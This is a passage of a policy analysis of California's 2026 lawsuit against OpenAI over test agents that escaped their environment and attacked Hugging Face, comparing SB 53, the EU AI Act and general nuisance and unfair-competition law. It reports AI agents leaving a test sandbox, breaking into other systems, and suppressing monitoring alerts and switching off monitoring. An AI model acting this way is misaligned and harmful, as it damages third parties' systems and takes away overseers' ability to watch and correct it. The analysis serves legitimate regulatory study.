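In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. He says the company had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, yet deliberately removed safeguards from models it was testing. He claims that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other people's computers. He also claims that the company misled the public by describing its tests as closely supervised.

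Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies obstructing him and told Myrow that it had briefed Bonta's office several times. It also says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. Anthropic's disclosures give that complaint some support, but Bonta's case depends on what OpenAI told the public and his office as well as on what its agents did.

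The complaint's caption cites two laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A section of the state's 1872 Civil Code lets public officials act against a *public nuisance*, meaning something that harms a whole community or a large number of people. Bonta does not mention SB 53 in the caption or the complaint's opening paragraphs.

SB 53 could still support the state's case. The "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over a breach of another statute, which might include SB 53. But the penalties suggest that no claim rests on SB 53 directly. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant per violation, according to IBTimes UK, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. The Los Angeles Times also describes the unfair competition claim as one about "unfair" and "fraudulent" practices, and neither of those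 branches requires a breach of another statute.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of its published framework, ignoring them was a breach of SB 53. But in the opening of the complaint, he uses the allegation to argue that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading, a much older kind of claim.

Bonta had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. They have no compute threshold, so the state does not have to prove how much computing power went into an unreleased prototype. They also set no minimum for deaths or damage, and they offer remedies beyond the fines in SB 53. Bonta wants court orders to change how OpenAI operates and wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

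If California relied mostly or entirely on older laws, its response supports the case *Law Proofing the Future* makes for relying on general law, as well as Kapoor and Narayanan's confidence in liability. It offers much less support for the frontier rules written by 2025, since Bonta could have brought much the same suit without SB 53. The older laws are also probably less vulnerable to federal preemption. The White House's preemption proposal of March 2026 would have left states their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, so a similar suit might survive even if Congress displaced SB 53.

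General law has its own drawbacks. A company may not learn what "unfair" or "nuisance" means for AI testing until a judge decides, which can take a very long time. Local governments in California sued paint companies over lead paint as a public nuisance in 2000, and the case didn't settle until 2019. The court would also have to distinguish careless testing from testing in general, which has obvious public value. Bonta argues that the possible harm from unsafe tests outweighs their social value. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute, which exists to make AI safer, also lost control of agents in a hacking test that summer. Whether a test was careless presumably depends on how well the tester supervised the agents and how soon it stopped them. Judges would have had to decide a similar question of reasonable care under SB 1047.

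According to Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted by Myrow, a judge in the suit could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better, and discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial might leave much of that evidence private.

During the state's inquiry, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one in July. Still, the number suggests a recurring failure rather than a freak accident, and the public might not have learned the number without the investigation.

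The suit is also evidence against regulatory capture, because California sued OpenAI despite strong financial reasons to leave it alone. According to the Los Angeles Times' account of an August report, investors put $366 billion into Californian AI companies in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

California had also supervised OpenAI more closely than most regulators could. In 2025 Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's corporate restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter relaying a Politico report. The agreement did not prevent the attack. A committee that reviews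 models one by one may pay little attention to the environment where engineers test them.

### Models that do harm before release

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* indicates that OpenAI had released, or was about to release, one of the two models in the July test but never released the other. The unreleased prototype was mainly responsible for the attack. Whether the new laws cover such a model depends on their definitions, and the EU and California made opposite choices.

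The EU AI Act's duties apply to models on the market. The Act leaves prototypes out of its definition of a general-purpose model and exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Article 2 does not extend this exemption to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI meant its test to stay inside such an environment. A lawyer for the Commission could argue that the test became a real-world one when the agents reached the internet and attacked a real company. That reading looks strained, because the definition refers to deliberate trials that gather data on a system's performance.

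The Commission has clearer authority over the released model, because the provider of a model with systemic risk must also assess risks from its development. The AI Office could therefore ask how OpenAI tested that model and why the test environment failed. It might also learn about the prototype, since both models took part in the same test. But this option exists only because the test happened to include a released model, and officials would not have it if a company tested only prototypes.

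SB 53 applies earlier, before a model's release. It defines a frontier model by training compute, regardless of whether the model has been released, and its catastrophic risks include sufficiently large dangers from development or internal use. The duty to publish a report on a model's abilities and risks begins at release, but a large developer's duties on internal use apply before then.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
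|---|---|---|
| Covers a prototype that its developer has never released | Probably not | Yes, if training took more than 10^26 FLOP |
| Duties while the developer tests that prototype | None specific to it, though a released model in the same test brings duties of its own | Follow the published framework, including on internal use |
| Attack on another company that injures nobody | Reportable if serious and if it involves a covered model | Reportable only if it also meets the law's test for deception, or causes harm on a catastrophic scale |
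| Main sanctions | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; limits on a model's availability | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 thus covers the right models, but its narrow definition of a reportable incident may leave out the July attack. The law's rule on deceptive models may better fit another of OpenAI's disclosures. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says the company reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exemption for behaviour that a test was designed to bring out would not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that their behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely. If both were true, OpenAI had 15 days to report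 it to the Office of Emergency Services.

The public cannot check whether it did, because these reports are confidential and the first official summary is not due until 2027. SB 53 may have worked better than it appears from outside. But if the reports had covered most of the 80 losses of control, the attorney general would have had less reason to complain that he lacked "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

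SB 53's whistleblower rules protect certain employees who report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues, but they do not cover disclosures to outside evaluators, who may be best able to understand them. Around the end of September, OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Duball cites. One of them had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood Research, which were reviewing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. The public does not know exactly what they shared.

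### Proposals to amend SB 53

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to close the gap by extending SB 53 to models that cause harm before release. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had urged the state to avoid duplicating other governments' rules, and pointed out that the EU's Code of Practice already contained similar requirements. The change of position is welcome, but it was also convenient, because an extended law would bind Anthropic and Google as well, and a company that expects a lawsuit has reason to show that it supports stronger rules.

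SB 53 already applies to unreleased models, so adding the words "before release" would achieve little. Legislators would need to widen the list of reportable incidents to cover agents that escape a test or break into someone else's system, whether or not anyone is hurt. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress in July, already treats loss of control this way. Legislators could also require developers to meet minimum standards for isolating and monitoring dangerous tests, which would address the cause of the July attack rather than how such incidents are reported. That would be a bigger step, because SB 53 leaves such choices to each company.

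A wider reporting duty could overwhelm the state with trivial cases, as the expert group that advised Newsom had feared. But OpenAI's own count was about 80 losses of control, and a state office could manage to read that many reports.

An amendment that the legislature passes in the ordinary way during 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after the attack, unless two thirds of each house voted to treat it as urgent. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will be in Congress by then.

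### Quick action after the harm

The dates are somewhat encouraging for supporters of ordinary governance. California sued 18 weeks after the attack, and the EU's new office began formally questioning companies within a month of gaining the power to do so. Neither needed emergency powers or a new statute. The state's investigators also had several laws to choose from, so they could act despite the gaps in SB 53. This is roughly how Kapoor and Narayanan would expect a society to deal with a dangerous but survivable accident.

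Critics can point to the same dates. Every official step in the table came after the agents had broken into Hugging Face, and officials learned of the attack from company announcements. No regulator is known to have fined OpenAI or Anthropic over these incidents, and no court has ruled that either broke the law. The attack ended 20 days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Having them earlier would probably not have prevented the attack, because of the exemption for prototypes, but the Commission could have begun asking how OpenAI tested its released models.

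The critics' point about timing does not apply to every law, because most enforcement begins after something has gone wrong. A murder trial, for example, does not show that the law against murder failed. But legislators wrote SB 53 and the EU's rules for systemic risk to make companies prevent disasters, and the evidence from July counts against them on that measure. OpenAI had published a framework, as SB 53 requires, and had signed the EU's Code, but agents still escaped from its test environment. The rules may have prevented other accidents that nobody knows about, but there is no public evidence that they did.

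How much the delay matters depends on the size of the next accident. Hugging Face recovered, and 18 weeks was soon enough for a case meant mainly to change how OpenAI runs its tests. But a response that takes 18 weeks would be too late if agents did irreversible damage in two and a half days.

There were earlier warnings. An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government health statistics portal in June, according to Myrow, and Anthropic's incidents went back to April. If companies had recognised these cases at the time and had to report them within 15 days, officials might have known of the pattern before 11 July and had a chance to ask how laboratories were isolating their tests. But a reporting duty works only if companies notice what their agents are doing, and Bonta says OpenAI learned of the July attack only after Hugging Face told it.
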